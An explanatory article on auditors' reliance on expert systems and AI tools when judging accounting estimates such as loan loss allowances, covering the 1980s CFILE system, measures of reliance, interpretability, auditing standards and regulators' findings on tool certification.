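# How Auditors Decide Whether to Rely on Expert Systems When Judging Accounting Estimates

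## The estimate, the auditor and the system's advice

An accounting estimate is an amount in a company's financial statements that nobody can observe directly, so the company arrives at it through assumptions and judgement. Examples include the losses a bank expects on its loans and the value of a patent. The company's auditors, outside accountants who examine the statements, must decide whether they can accept these estimates. Since the 1980s, audit firms have built computer systems to help them. The auditor or the firm enters facts about the item, and the system produces a conclusion, often an amount. The auditor may follow that conclusion, give it less weight or set it aside. The early versions were expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying rules taken from human experts. Newer systems derive their method from data. The term "advisory system" covers both, because a professional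 still makes the decision.

An accounting estimate usually has no right answer available when the auditor decides whether to rely on the system, and sometimes it never has one. This makes the decision harder, because the auditor can't simply check how often the system has been right.

### What the auditor signs, and who does the work

An audit opinion states whether a company's financial statements as a whole present its position fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. "Material" means large enough to influence the people who use the statements. The opinion gives reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and does not certify each figure separately. The auditor can therefore judge whether management's estimate is reasonable without having to find the one correct amount. If the estimate is unreasonable, the auditor recommends a correction, called a proposed adjustment.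 If management refuses to record it and the difference is material, the auditor has to modify the opinion.

In the audit team's hierarchy, a senior, typically with a few years' experience, does much of the detailed work at the client. A manager supervises and reviews, and a partner signs the opinion. Kelly, Ribar and Willingham (1986), in *Interim Report on the Development of an Expert System*, described CFILE, a loan-loss program they were building at the audit firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. They considered the senior the right person to evaluate loans on a real audit, and took partners' judgements as the standard to reach. The team's choice of tools does not change who is responsible for the audit. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, states in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* that the firm and the engagement partner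 keep full responsibility for audit quality.

For harder valuations, the team brings in a human specialist in valuation or credit, whose work serves as audit evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, lists goodwill impairments, insurance reserves, intangible assets and pension obligations as examples in its staff *Spotlight* (2025). Some firms also pool expertise. EY has central teams that concentrate on difficult accounting for impairments and business combinations, according to Bloomberg Government's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*. Auditors therefore already take advice from people when an advisory system is introduced.

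### Why estimates resist checking

Accounting estimates rest on forecasts, which an auditor cannot check directly the way they can confirm a cash balance with the bank or count the goods in a warehouse. To value a patent, for example, an accountant projects the cash it will bring in over its life and discounts that cash to a present value. Small changes in the growth rate or the discount rate can change the result by a material amount. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) uses such a case in an experiment with auditors. A fictional oil and gas company has written down a drilling patent by $13.2 million. The audit firm's own valuation system uses a forecast of slower economic growth over the next ten years, and its figure implies a further loss of $10.5 million. Most of the gap comes from the assumed growth of patent revenue.

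Management chooses the assumptions, and it also has an interest in the result because a smaller write-down means a higher reported profit. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that the subjective assumptions in estimates leave them open to management bias, and that auditors may anchor on management's number and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Earlier research that Ulla and Commerford cite found that auditors were less likely to adjust management's estimates when uncertainty was greater. This may be partly reasonable, since a wide range of defensible amounts is more likely to contain management's figure, but it also gives management the most room to report the number it prefers on the most uncertain items.

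Kelly and colleagues listed the lack of feedback among the reasons why auditing looked poorly suited to expert systems. Many areas of auditing have no mechanism that separates correct decisions from incorrect ones, so firms judge the quality of work by the process documented in the working papers. Auditors learn to accept methods quite unlike their own as long as these appear reasonable. As a result, they argued, the profession had no clearly defined group of experts who found material errors more often than others did. They replied that expertise existed but was spread out, and that building a system would clarify what counted as a correct judgement. This was more a hope than an argument. The lack of feedback affects any advisory system for estimates, because a developer who cannot tell which past judgements were right has to copy judgements that other people respected.

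### The loan loss allowance

A bank's loan loss allowance, which older sources call the reserve, is the amount it deducts from its loans for those it expects not to collect. A bank with $1 billion of loans and an allowance of $20 million reports net loans of $980 million. If it raises the allowance by $5 million, its profit before tax falls by $5 million in that period, even if no borrower has missed a payment. When the PCAOB announced its guidance on estimates in May 2025, it named allowances for credit losses among the estimates that appear throughout financial statements and often have a substantial effect on results.

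Two accounting regimes now govern the allowance in most large economies. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board requires the current expected credit loss model, known as CECL, while the international standard is IFRS 9. Both replaced rules under which a bank waited for a sign that a loss had occurred before recording it, and both require banks to forecast losses instead. Under CECL, the bank records expected losses over the life of the loan from the day it makes the loan. Under IFRS 9, the bank initially records only the losses on a sound new loan from defaults that could happen within the next twelve months, and it moves to lifetime losses once the loan's credit risk has increased significantly. Accounting Today's *Assessing credit losses in financial statement audits* describes both as requiring expected losses over the life of the asset, which is right for CECL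 but too broad for IFRS 9.

Under IFRS 9, the judgement that a borrower's risk has risen "significantly" can multiply the allowance almost fivefold, even if no forecast changes, because the allowance then covers lifetime rather than twelve-month expected losses. For a five-year loan of $10 million, with a 2% chance of default each year and a loss of 20% of the balance if the borrower defaults, the twelve-month figure is $40,000 and the lifetime figure is about $192,000, ignoring repayments and discounting.

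A common way to calculate the amount, under either regime, is the expected-loss formula:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Exposure is the amount the borrower owes at default. Loss given default is the share of that amount the bank fails to recover after selling any collateral (property or securities the borrower pledged).

Suppose a borrower owes $10 million and has a 20% chance of default. If the collateral would fetch $9 million, the bank would lose $1 million in a default, or 10% of the exposure, and the expected loss is 0.20 × 0.10 × $10 million = $0.2 million. If the collateral would fetch only $8 million, the loss given default is 20% and the expected loss is $0.4 million, so lowering the appraiser's valuation by one ninth doubles the allowance. If the probability of default is also uncertain, anywhere from 15% to 25%, and the collateral is worth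 between $8 million and $9 million, the defensible estimates range from $0.15 million to $0.5 million. An item's measurement uncertainty is the range of amounts that a company could reasonably report for it.

With collateral worth $9 million, the bank will lose either nothing or $1 million on this loan, not the estimated $0.2 million, so neither outcome shows whether the estimate was good. A portfolio provides more evidence, but chance still matters. If 100 such loans each had a 20% chance of default, and defaults were independent, the number of defaults would fall between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. Sixteen defaults would be consistent with a true rate of either 15% or 20%. Real defaults also cluster in recessions, which widens the range further. Loans are still a favourable case for checking estimates, because the bank eventually learns who repaid.

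### Kinds of system, and what firms use now

CFILE was a rule-based expert system. Such systems use if-then rules that their developers drew from experienced practitioners. The same answers to the system's questions always produce the same conclusion, and a user can in principle read the rule that produced it.

A machine-learning system derives its method from past cases. Given several thousand old loans whose outcomes are known, a program estimates how borrowers' characteristics relate to later default, then applies that relation to a new borrower. Ulla and Commerford note that such a model can contain millions of parameters that no one wrote. They also separate static algorithms, whose factors and weights stay fixed, from learning algorithms, which adapt as new data arrive. A machine-learning model can be static, because a firm can train it on data and then freeze it. The available records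 limit what a model can learn. Loan records show whether borrowers repaid, but the records for a patent that nobody sells are mostly other people's appraisals.

Language models generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists the resulting weaknesses, including fabricated information, omissions and faulty reasoning, and notes that the models are often poor at computation unless designers connect them to a calculating tool. A language model might read a loan file and draft the case for a larger allowance while another component produces the number. The guidance allows for such combinations, naming "provision estimation components" as an example of the predictive machine learning that a larger system may include. It also covers agentic systems, in which a language model plans and carries out several steps toward a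 goal with some autonomy.

The published evidence suggests that audit firms in 2025 and 2026 have used machine learning mainly on transactions and language models mainly on documents. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) drew on answers given in 2024 by the six largest UK firms. They were beginning to run machine learning over full sets of journal entries or revenue transactions to pick out unusual items, and used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reported that transaction scoring and automated evidence matching were increasingly common. Some firms had started to use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, though the FRC saw only limited use of it on audits in the past year. The factsheet's list of current and potential uses includes summarising minutes, translating, classifying contracts and checking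 arithmetic, but nothing that produces a figure for an estimate.

According to AB magazine's *Audit's not so secret agents*, EY gave AI agents part of its work on journal entries, more than 1.4 trillion lines a year, in April 2026 and expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. If that happens, agents will also help audit estimates. The clearest named example of AI applied to valuation is older. Ulla and Commerford cite Deloitte documents from 2021 on Omnia DNAV, a platform for auditors of investment funds whose functions include producing independent valuations. On this evidence, systems that give the auditor a figure for a loan loss allowance are better documented for the 1980s than for today. Much of what researchers know about how auditors treat such figures comes from experiments with invented systems.

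### Reliance and how researchers measure it

Reliance is how far the auditor's final judgement follows the system's output. Over-reliance means following the output more than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means following it less. An override is a decision to depart from the system's conclusion, and it is not necessarily under-reliance. For example, an auditor has good reason to override a system that holds only last year's accounts if the auditor knows that the borrower lost its largest customer last week.

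Statistics gives "warrants" an exact meaning in a simple case. Suppose the auditor's errors and the system's errors are independent and neither leans high or low. The combination with the smallest expected squared error then gives the system a weight of

auditor's error variance ÷ (auditor's error variance + system's error variance)

If the auditor and the system are equally accurate, the auditor should move halfway toward the system's estimate. If the system's error variance is a third of the auditor's, the system's estimate should get a weight of 0.75. For accounting estimates, nobody knows either variance with much confidence, and the errors may not be independent, since both auditor and system may draw on data from management.

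What researchers can measure is how far people actually move. The usual yardstick is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose an auditor first puts the expected loss on the $10 million loan at $0.2 million, sees the system's figure of $0.4 million, and settles on $0.25 million. The auditor has moved $0.05 million towards a figure that was $0.2 million away, so the weight of advice is 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. A weight of zero means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of one means the auditor adopted it fully. One way to detect algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice more when it comes from a computer, is to compare the weights people give to identical advice from a computer and from a person.

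The measure cannot show whether the auditor was right to follow the advice. A weight of 0.25 would be too high if the system used an outdated appraisal and the collateral is really worth $9 million, but too low if the auditor had missed a fall in property prices. A group's average weight also doesn't show how individuals responded, since a mean of 0.5 may come from people who all moved halfway toward the advice or from a group in which half accepted it and half ignored it.

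The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it needs an initial judgement, and auditors often begin from management's number without forming one of their own. Ulla and Commerford therefore used two measures. In their second experiment, business graduates playing company managers valued the patent and then saw a system figure set 20% below their own. Fixing the gap mattered because people give less weight to advice the further it lies from their first opinion. In the first experiment, auditors saw both the client's figure and the system's, and the researchers measured reliance by the adjustment the auditors proposed. An auditor who proposed the full $10.5 million had adopted the system's figure, and one who proposed nothing had kept management's. This measure is closer to how audits work, but it mixes two attitudes, since a large adjustment can come from trust in the system or from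 distrust of the client.

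## How a loan-loss expert system reaches its conclusion

Peat Marwick built CFILE, short for "credit file analysis", in 1985 and 1986. It is a useful system to examine because its builders published its screens, one of its rules and two of its reports on the same loan. An auditor used CFILE on one loan at a time, and it returned a reserve as a percentage of the loan, in one of nine bands from no reserve, through 1–10%, up to 75–100%.

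Kelly and colleagues chose this task because bank audits made up a large part of the firm's work and because they saw it as a classification problem, in which the auditor sorts each loan into a band. Rule-based programs had already handled such problems. The firm had no artificial intelligence staff, so it hired a consultant, who drew on the knowledge of a bank audit partner. The team used a shell, a commercial program that applies rules the buyer writes. In *Review of Expert Systems in Auditing* (1989), O'Leary and Watkins identified the shell as Insight II and put the effort at about three person-years. A single researcher at the firm used the same shell to build, in several weeks, a system for interpreting the accounting standard on futures contracts. Much of the guidance for that system came from the professional literature, whereas the CFILE team had to get it from bank auditors.

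### A session with the program

The program first asked about the loan's size, its due date and any collateral or guarantees, and the answers determined its next questions. If the borrower had pledged bank deposits, the program asked whether the bank had the legal right to take them in a default, and it might also ask whether the deposits secured another loan. If the bank could take the deposits and they were enough to cover the loan, the session ended with no reserve.

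Otherwise the program analysed the loan as if it were unsecured, using up to three intermediate conclusions: the borrower's current financial condition, the history of the loan, and the borrower's expected cash flow. Each was based on narrower judgements. Financial condition, for instance, depended on short-term liquidity (the ability to pay bills due soon), financial risk and business risk.

This process resembles backward chaining, in which a program starts from the conclusion it has to reach, finds the rules that could establish it, and asks only for the facts those rules need. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting*, O'Leary described it as the normal method for accounting systems, since the goal is known from the start.

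CFILE stopped asking questions once it had enough information to reach a conclusion. If a loan fell due within twelve months and the borrower's financial condition was very strong, the program returned no reserve without asking about loan history or cash flow. The prototype accepted only loans due on demand or within a year, so in practice a very strong financial condition was enough to produce that result. Kelly and colleagues regarded the ability to reach a conclusion from so few facts as a hallmark of expertise. But it also meant that the auditor never entered facts that might have changed the answer, such as payments the borrower had missed since its last balance sheet.

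The system displayed its questions in shorthand, with optional help screens that gave more detail. One yes-or-no question read "current assets used for new commitments". According to its help screen, the question was whether there was a significant chance that the borrower would commit at least 25% of its cash, receivables and marketable securities to a major new project, or take on significant new short-term debts for one. A continuing problem such as a legal dispute could also call for a yes. An auditor who read only the short wording could easily have answered no for a borrower in the middle of a lawsuit.

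The prototype had other limits. It handled only unsecured loans and loans secured by bank deposits or marketable securities. It needed two years of financial information from the borrower if audited, or three years if unaudited. Its cash-flow analysis was thin, and it could not analyse a bankruptcy or a liquidation.

### Rule 3850

At any question the auditor could press a key and see the rule that had prompted it. The published example, Rule 3850, rates the borrower's short-term liquidity. It has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

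1. The quick ratio is weak. This ratio divides cash, marketable securities and receivables by the debts due within a year.
2. The current ratio is moderate. This ratio has the same denominator but counts all current assets, including inventory.
3. The current ratio has been decreasing.
4. The loan officer, the bank employee who handles the loan, appears to believe that the borrower's liquidity is strong.

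When all four conditions hold, the rule rates liquidity as "moderate" with a certainty factor of 100 and gives the other ratings (very strong, strong, weak and very weak) a factor of 0.

A borrower with $1 million in cash and receivables, $1.5 million of inventory and $2 million of debts due within a year has a current ratio of 1.25 and a quick ratio of 0.5, so it can pay those debts only if it sells inventory. The auditor apparently had to judge whether 1.25 counted as "moderate", since Kelly and colleagues wrote that they would have preferred a model that worked from facts rather than users' judgements of how strong the current ratio was.

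A certainty factor is a number that expresses how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion. O'Leary quotes a rule from another auditing system in which three conditions support a conclusion about data controls with a factor of about 0.8 out of 1, which leaves some room for doubt. Rule 3850 leaves no room for doubt, so once its four conditions hold, the program treats the borrower's liquidity as moderate, no matter how close each answer was to the next category.

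William Messier, an accounting professor who had helped build an expert system for computer audits, discussed the project at the symposium where Kelly and colleagues presented it. In *Discussant's Response to "Interim Report on the Development of an Expert System"*, Messier (1986) objected that they had not explained how the program combined uncertain evidence. He guessed from the certainty factors that it used some kind of Bayesian process, an approach other researchers were then criticising. He also wanted to know how many rules there were, because a large set may contain inconsistencies. He calculated that four conditions with five possible values each would allow 625 versions of this one rule. The correct maximum is 375, because the loan-officer question offered only three answers, but his concern still applies. O'Leary reported that Peat Marwick's loan system had over 1,000 rules, though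 he described it as covering term loans, so he may have had a different version in mind.

The fourth condition deserves the most attention from an auditor because the loan officer works for the bank, which is the client. The auditor also enters what the officer seems to believe, judging from the officer's comments, rather than the officer's stated opinion. Kelly and colleagues recorded auditors thinking aloud during the later field test. Their early analysis suggested that the auditors gave quite different weight to information depending on how recent it was and how independent its source was, neither of which is a condition in Rule 3850.

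### The $150,000 loan

Kelly and colleagues ran the program twice on a $150,000 loan to a company they called XYZ, changing only the answer about the loan officer's opinion. In both reports, the program rated the borrower's future cash flow as weak and its past loan performance as moderate. It also listed pledged bank deposits with an accessible value of $100,000 and treated $90,000 of that as available to cover the loan.

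In one report, the program rated the borrower's current financial condition as weak and suggested a reserve of 25–34% if the loan were unsecured. After taking the collateral into account, it recommended no reserve. In the other report, it rated the condition as moderate and recommended no reserve even before considering the collateral. Kelly and colleagues do not say which answer produced which report, though presumably the more favourable opinion led to the better rating.

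Changing one answer therefore moved the unsecured reserve across four bands, from 25–34% to zero, a difference of $37,500 to $51,000 on a loan of this size. The final recommendation was the same both times only because of the borrower's deposits. For a borrower with the same finances but no deposits, the system would have recommended a substantial reserve or none, depending on how the auditor read a few remarks in the credit file.

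The collateral step is less clear than the rest. The program could have netted the deposits in two ways, and the arithmetic for both is added here, since the published reports give only the percentages and the recommendation:

- It could have set the deposits against the estimated loss. A reserve of 25–34% on $150,000 is $37,500 to $51,000, the $90,000 of deposits more than covers it, and no reserve remains.
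- It could have applied the percentage only to the part of the loan that the deposits left uncovered. That part is $60,000, and 25–34% of it is $15,000 to $20,400.

The recommendation of no reserve fits the first method, but Kelly and colleagues do not state which one the program used. The right method depends on what the 30% means. If it means that the borrower will repay exactly 70% of the loan, the bank recovers the other $45,000 from the deposits and loses nothing. If it means a 30% chance that the borrower repays nothing, the expected loss is $18,000, because in that event the bank takes the $90,000 in deposits and loses the other $60,000. Real loans lie somewhere between these cases, and an auditor would need to know which one the rules assumed.

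Each printed report ended with a statement that the preparer agreed with the conclusion and "the underlying reasoning", and a line for the preparer to sign. For this loan, the printed page did not show the reasoning about the collateral.

### The field test

In late February and early March 1986, the team tried the prototype on 16 loans at two large regional banks and two smaller community banks, all of them clients. They gave priority to loans for which the bank or the audit team had already set a reserve. Three auditors took part: the partner whose expertise the rules copied, a second bank audit partner who knew the model only slightly, and a senior who had never audited a bank. Each judged a loan first from the file and then again with CFILE. The expert partner was ill during the work at the first bank and saw only ten of the loans.

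The team counted the auditor and the program as agreeing when the auditor's own reserve fell within the program's range or on its boundary. The counts below are calculated from the team's published percentages.

| Auditor | Same band, all loans | Same answer on whether to reserve | Same band, where auditor and program both set a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert partner | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 3 of 3 |
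| Second partner | 11 of 16 (69%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 1 of 3 |
| Senior | 10 of 16 (62%) | 14 of 16 (88%) | 1 of 5 |

Most of the agreement came from loans that needed no reserve. Working alone, the expert partner set no reserve on seven of his ten loans, so a program that always answered "no reserve" would have agreed with him on seven, compared with CFILE's nine. The counts imply that such a program would have agreed with the second partner on between 10 and 13 of the 16 loans, compared with CFILE's 11, and with the senior on between 9 and 11, compared with CFILE's 10. CFILE's rate of agreement was therefore no better than that program's for the second partner and the senior.

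Kelly and colleagues also compared the program's results across users. For ten of the loans, every user got a result of no reserve. For the other six, pairs of users got matching results in only 5 of 16 comparisons (31%). Since the rules were the same in every run, the users must have answered the questions differently.

The program was meant to bring seniors' judgements closer to those of partners, but it made no net difference. The senior agreed with the partners in 69% of cases without the program and changed four decisions when using it, two towards the partners' judgement and two away from it.

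The builders blamed the disagreements first on the questions. The expert partner had in effect written them, so he knew what each one meant and what each answer would do, while the other two had only the cryptic wording and the help screens. The builders also suspected that the rules were too shallow and left too much to the user's judgement. They thought it less likely that the nine bands were finer than the experts' own judgement, because the disagreements followed no pattern. They warned against drawing negative conclusions from the test and planned to rewrite the questions, train users and deepen the rules.

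The $150,000 loan supports their suspicion about user judgement. If one reading of a loan officer's comments can move a reserve by four bands, two careful auditors can easily get different amounts from the same rules. The expert's nine agreements with the program are weaker evidence for the rules than they look, because he had judged each loan before using the program and knew how his answers would affect its conclusion.

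Without the program, the two partners agreed on nine of the ten loans they both reviewed and were one band apart on the tenth. One recommended 75% for that loan and the other 50%, a difference that would come to $250,000 on a $1 million loan. The partner who gave the lower figure had read a hopeful article about the borrower in a business journal on the flight to the bank's city. Kelly and colleagues concluded that the model would need to take more account of such information.

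Messier thought the team should have tested the program against loan outcomes rather than partners' judgments. Auditors eventually learn whether short-term loans are repaid, although the team had accepted a lack of feedback as a feature of auditing in general. The team could have used loans from earlier years for which the bank already knew how much it had collected. Messier also suggested comparing the program's results with the conclusions of the banks' actual audit teams.

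He was unimpressed by the agreement on whether a reserve was needed at all, because the size of the reserve determines whether a misstatement is material. Auditors are interested in the loans that need a reserve, and the test included very few of them. He was also less hopeful than the builders about solving the problem with the wording of the questions. He and a colleague had met it when they tested their own system, and he knew of no easy solution.

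### What came after CFILE

Peat Marwick continued the project, which by 1989 was also called Loanprobe. O'Leary and Watkins called it the firm's best-known expert system but did not report how many audits used it. McCarthy, Denna and Gal (1990) wrote in *Expert Systems and AI-Based Decision Support in Auditing* that several other firms had released expert systems that were then in use. Their example, Coopers & Lybrand's Risk Advisor, helped auditors identify risks while planning an audit, which is a different task from proposing an amount for an estimate.

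John Willingham, one of CFILE's three builders, wrote a 1997 article with William Wright about a model that estimates what portion of a commercial loan is uncollectible. They built it from structured interviews and problem-solving sessions with highly experienced loan auditors. As in CFILE, if-then rules select and weigh information, the results feed a hierarchy of intermediate conclusions, and the model prints its line of reasoning along with its answer. Wright and Willingham presented the model as a way to understand how auditors make this judgement. The article's summary in the American Accounting Association's *Contents of Auditing* (1997) mentions validation evidence but no use on audits.

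Peat Marwick became part of KPMG in a 1987 merger, and the firm later returned to the problem with a different technology. IBM (2016) announced in March 2016 that KPMG would use IBM's Watson systems in professional services, particularly audit. A KPMG representative told eWeek that the firm had engaged Watson to build a prototype for auditing banks' credit ratings. It would take in many credit files, be "taught to make judgments" and return a list of exceptions. Bank Director's *How Technology Could Improve a Bank's Audit* describes a KPMG prototype that would read a bank's loan files and propose a grade for each loan. Auditors would then focus on the loans where this grade was most likely to differ from the bank's.

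The change in technology also changed the task. CFILE gave an auditor a reserve amount for a single loan. The later prototype was meant to cover far more loans than auditors could read and point them to the doubtful ones, so someone else would have to set the reserve.

There is little sign that it was used in real audits. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, still wrote that KPMG "is developing" an AI system for commercial loan grades, citing a 2016 source. None of these accounts describes a successor to CFILE that sets loan reserves on real engagements.

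### Reading rules and reading learned models

An auditor using CFILE could see the rule behind any question, the reason for pursuing that rule, and the effect of changing a single answer. Kelly and colleagues called the model a "transparent box" and expected it to keep users from accepting or rejecting it wholesale, as they thought often happened with other programs.

Someone who disagreed with Rule 3850 could therefore say exactly why. For example, a reviewer might argue that a loan officer's optimism should be given no weight when the quick ratio is weak and the current ratio is falling, and the team could rewrite the rule.

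Messier, however, found CFILE's explanations disappointing because they only displayed the rule in the program's own notation. Experts also want to know how a system reached its conclusion, and one rule out of hundreds shows only a small part of that. Rules also don't include the reasons behind them. Rule 3850 shows that a strong opinion from the loan officer goes with a rating of "moderate", but not why the expert partner thought so or whether such loans were repaid. O'Leary and Watkins add that research had found that computer auditors do not think in if-then rules, so a developer may lose information when converting their explanations into that form.

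With a learned model, how much an auditor can read depends on the kind of model. Some are as easy to read as CFILE. Suppose a bank fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, to its old loans and obtains this invented formula:

score = −3 + 1.5 × (1 if the borrower has missed a payment, otherwise 0) − 0.8 × current ratio

The probability of default is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). A borrower with a current ratio of 1.25 that has never missed a payment has a score of −4 and a 1.8% probability of default. If it has missed a payment, the score rises to −2.5 and the probability to 7.6%. The auditor can see how much weight a missed payment carries and can object that it is too low. The weights come from borrowers' actual behavior, whereas CFILE's rules came from a partner's opinion.

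Other learned models offer nothing comparable to read. One common type adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees. An auditor can print any one of them, but no single tree decides the grade. In neural networks, which include language models, hardly any of the numerical weights mean anything on their own. McCarthy and colleagues quote the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who said of programs in 1975 that "we can open them up and look inside". An auditor can still do this with a neural network, but would find a table of numbers rather than a policy on weak quick ratios.

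The auditor has to evaluate such a model from the outside. If the developer gives access, the auditor can examine the loans used to train it, check whether they resemble the client's loans, and look at its errors on loans not used in training. The auditor can also change one input and run the model again, as with CFILE. Other methods divide a prediction among the inputs and can show, for example, that the falling current ratio added two percentage points to the probability of default. This result describes how the model behaved for one borrower, but it does not establish that a falling ratio should count for that much, and different methods can divide the same prediction differently.

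A language model can also write a paragraph of reasons for its grade, which is easier to read than anything CFILE displayed. But the model generates these reasons as it generates any other text, so they may not be the ones that produced the grade, whereas Rule 3850 was part of the calculation. The written reasons are better treated as claims that the auditor can check against the loan file.

An expert system can also change after an auditor inspects it. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of an AI system, which allows for systems that adapt after deployment. The version of such a system that an auditor examined in October may not be the one that grades the loans in January, unless the firm freezes it or keeps a copy of each version. This does not seem to deter auditors. In Ulla and Commerford's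 experiment, they were more willing to rely on a learning algorithm than on a static one when measurement uncertainty was relatively high.

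## Testing whether the output is reliable enough to use

An auditor who relies on a system's figure must be able to defend it as audit evidence, and auditing standards set the minimum for doing so. Audit firms do much of the testing centrally before giving a tool to engagement teams, but each team must do some testing during the audit because only the team knows which loans the client holds.

### What the standards require

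The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the standard on estimates for audits of listed companies in the United States, lets the auditor test an estimate in three ways, alone or in combination:

- Test the company's process. The auditor examines the method, data and significant assumptions behind management's figure.
- Develop an independent expectation. The auditor calculates a figure using some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions, and compares it with management's.
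- Use later events. If a borrower repays in full in January, for example, the auditor learns something about the allowance the bank recorded for that loan in December.

ISA 540 (Revised), the international standard on estimates, offers the same three approaches. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, aimed to complete a review of how ISA 540 works in practice by the end of 2026, according to its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026).

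A system that proposes an allowance normally supplies an independent expectation. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor then needs "a reasonable basis" for the method and for any assumptions of their own. Inputs from management are still not independent when the auditor's program processes them, so the auditor has to test any bank loan records the program uses and judge whether any bank forecast of property prices it uses is reasonable.

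The auditor's expectation can be a range, but every value in it must be a reasonable outcome that the evidence supports. A range based on a model's margin of error may not meet that condition. For example, if a model puts the expected loss on a loan at $0.2 million and its past errors suggest a margin of $0.3 million either way, the range runs from −$0.1 million to $0.5 million. The lower end would mean that the bank expects to gain from a default. A range may also be wide because the model is poor rather than because the loss is truly uncertain, and an auditor who relied on such a range would accept almost any figure management chose.

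The rules on specialists do not cover expert systems themselves. Under AS 2501, the auditor follows AS 1210 for a specialist the auditor engages and an appendix of AS 1201 for one the auditor employs. An auditor can engage or employ a person or a firm, but not a program. ISA 620, the international standard on experts, also defines an auditor's expert as an individual or organisation. The auditor therefore can't rely on the program's credentials as if it were a specialist, and has to justify its method. If a human specialist runs the program, the specialist rules cover that person's work, but the auditor still has to ask why the specialist trusted the output.

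The PCAOB (2024) more recently amended AS 1105, the American standard on audit evidence, to deal with technology-assisted analysis. The changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first calendar year they cover. A new paragraph covers outside information that the company gives the auditor electronically, such as a spreadsheet of credit scores bought from an agency. The PCAOB (2025) explained in a policy statement that the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then carry out tests. This matters for advisory systems because much of their input arrives this way. CalCPA, the Californian accountants' society, points out that the amendments do not specifically address AI or how firms govern their AI tools.

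### What regulators have found and advised

Audit firms call their central testing "certification". In its 2025 review of the six largest UK firms, the FRC found that all six tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing the output with an expected result or reviewing the code. But only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template. The others said they would put such information in training material. Some older tools had never gone through formal certification. Most firms used the same process regardless of a tool's risk, and they acknowledged that it might not catch risks specific to AI.

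No firm formally measured whether its tools improved audits. Firms mostly monitored a tool by counting how many teams used it, typically for licensing purposes. They could therefore say that their tools had passed a test at release, but they had no systematic evidence of how well the tools worked afterwards. The firms gave this information in 2024 and may have improved since.

The FRC has since published two sets of guidance, neither of which replaces the auditing standards as the test of a firm's work. *AI in audit* (2025) covers what firms should document. The March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI covers how such tools fail and what firms can do about it. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the later guidance was the first of its kind from any audit regulator and was not prompted by deficiencies found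 in audits.

International guidance is at an earlier stage. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reported that firms struggled to evaluate whether tools were fit for purpose, and that practices such as repeated testing varied widely. In November 2026 the IAASB published the first of four guides on AI tools, which Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) describes as a conceptual foundation that adds no requirements. The other three, on testing before release, use on audits and monitoring afterwards, are due in 2027. The IAASB (2026) has also proposed changes to three standards, including the one on audit evidence. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB plans to issue final versions in late 2027.

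US PCAOB board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that firms needed clear guidance on validating and documenting AI models (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid that covers companies' and auditors' use of AI (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026).

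None of this guidance sets a threshold for how reliable the output must be. The FRC leaves firms to judge how much confidence they need in a tool, and says this depends on how the auditor will use the output. It allows a firm to accept a higher risk of faulty output if the procedure as a whole still leaves less audit risk than the alternatives.

### Source data and fit to the portfolio

Testing the data first makes sense because the auditor can't interpret a system's errors without knowing whether the inputs were right. A basic check is to compare the system's input file with the bank's ledger. If the ledger shows $1 billion of loans and the file totals $980 million, the missing $20 million may be loans the bank has moved to its problem-loan department, which are the ones most likely to need an allowance. Entries can be wrong even when the totals match, so the auditor also has to trace a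 sample back to loan agreements, payment records and appraisals. Typical errors are an appraisal from before a fall in property prices, or a payment history that was reset when the bank renegotiated the loan.

Bad data can also show up in the results. The FRC gives an invented example in which a tool searches for unusual accounting entries at a retailer. It flags a group of entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description, but the audit team finds that the amounts are correct. This suggests that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones, and the team finds that someone gave them the wrong description. The entries turn out to be genuine, but the tool flagged the wrong group. The team notices this only because the firm requires it to understand why each flagged entry is unusual. A bank that codes construction loans as ordinary mortgages could cause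 the same kind of error in a loan-grading model.

Even with correct data, a model may be unreliable if the client's loans differ from the loans used to train it. A model trained on mortgages to salaried households will also return a number for a hotel loan, usually without any warning. The auditor can compare the client's loans with the training loans by industry, size, region, collateral and past default rate. Signs of a mismatch include values outside the range of the training data and large errors in one segment, which an overall average can hide. For example, if a model's average error is 3% on nine tenths of the portfolio and 23% on the remaining tenth, the overall average is 5%.

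The FRC treats certification as approval of a tool for a particular use. A firm that has approved a tool for grading corporate loans would need to reconsider whether it works for farm loans. An engagement team can tell whether an approval covers its own use of a tool only if it knows the tool's limits, but four of the six firms did not record those limits when they certified a tool.

### Method, assumptions and repeated runs

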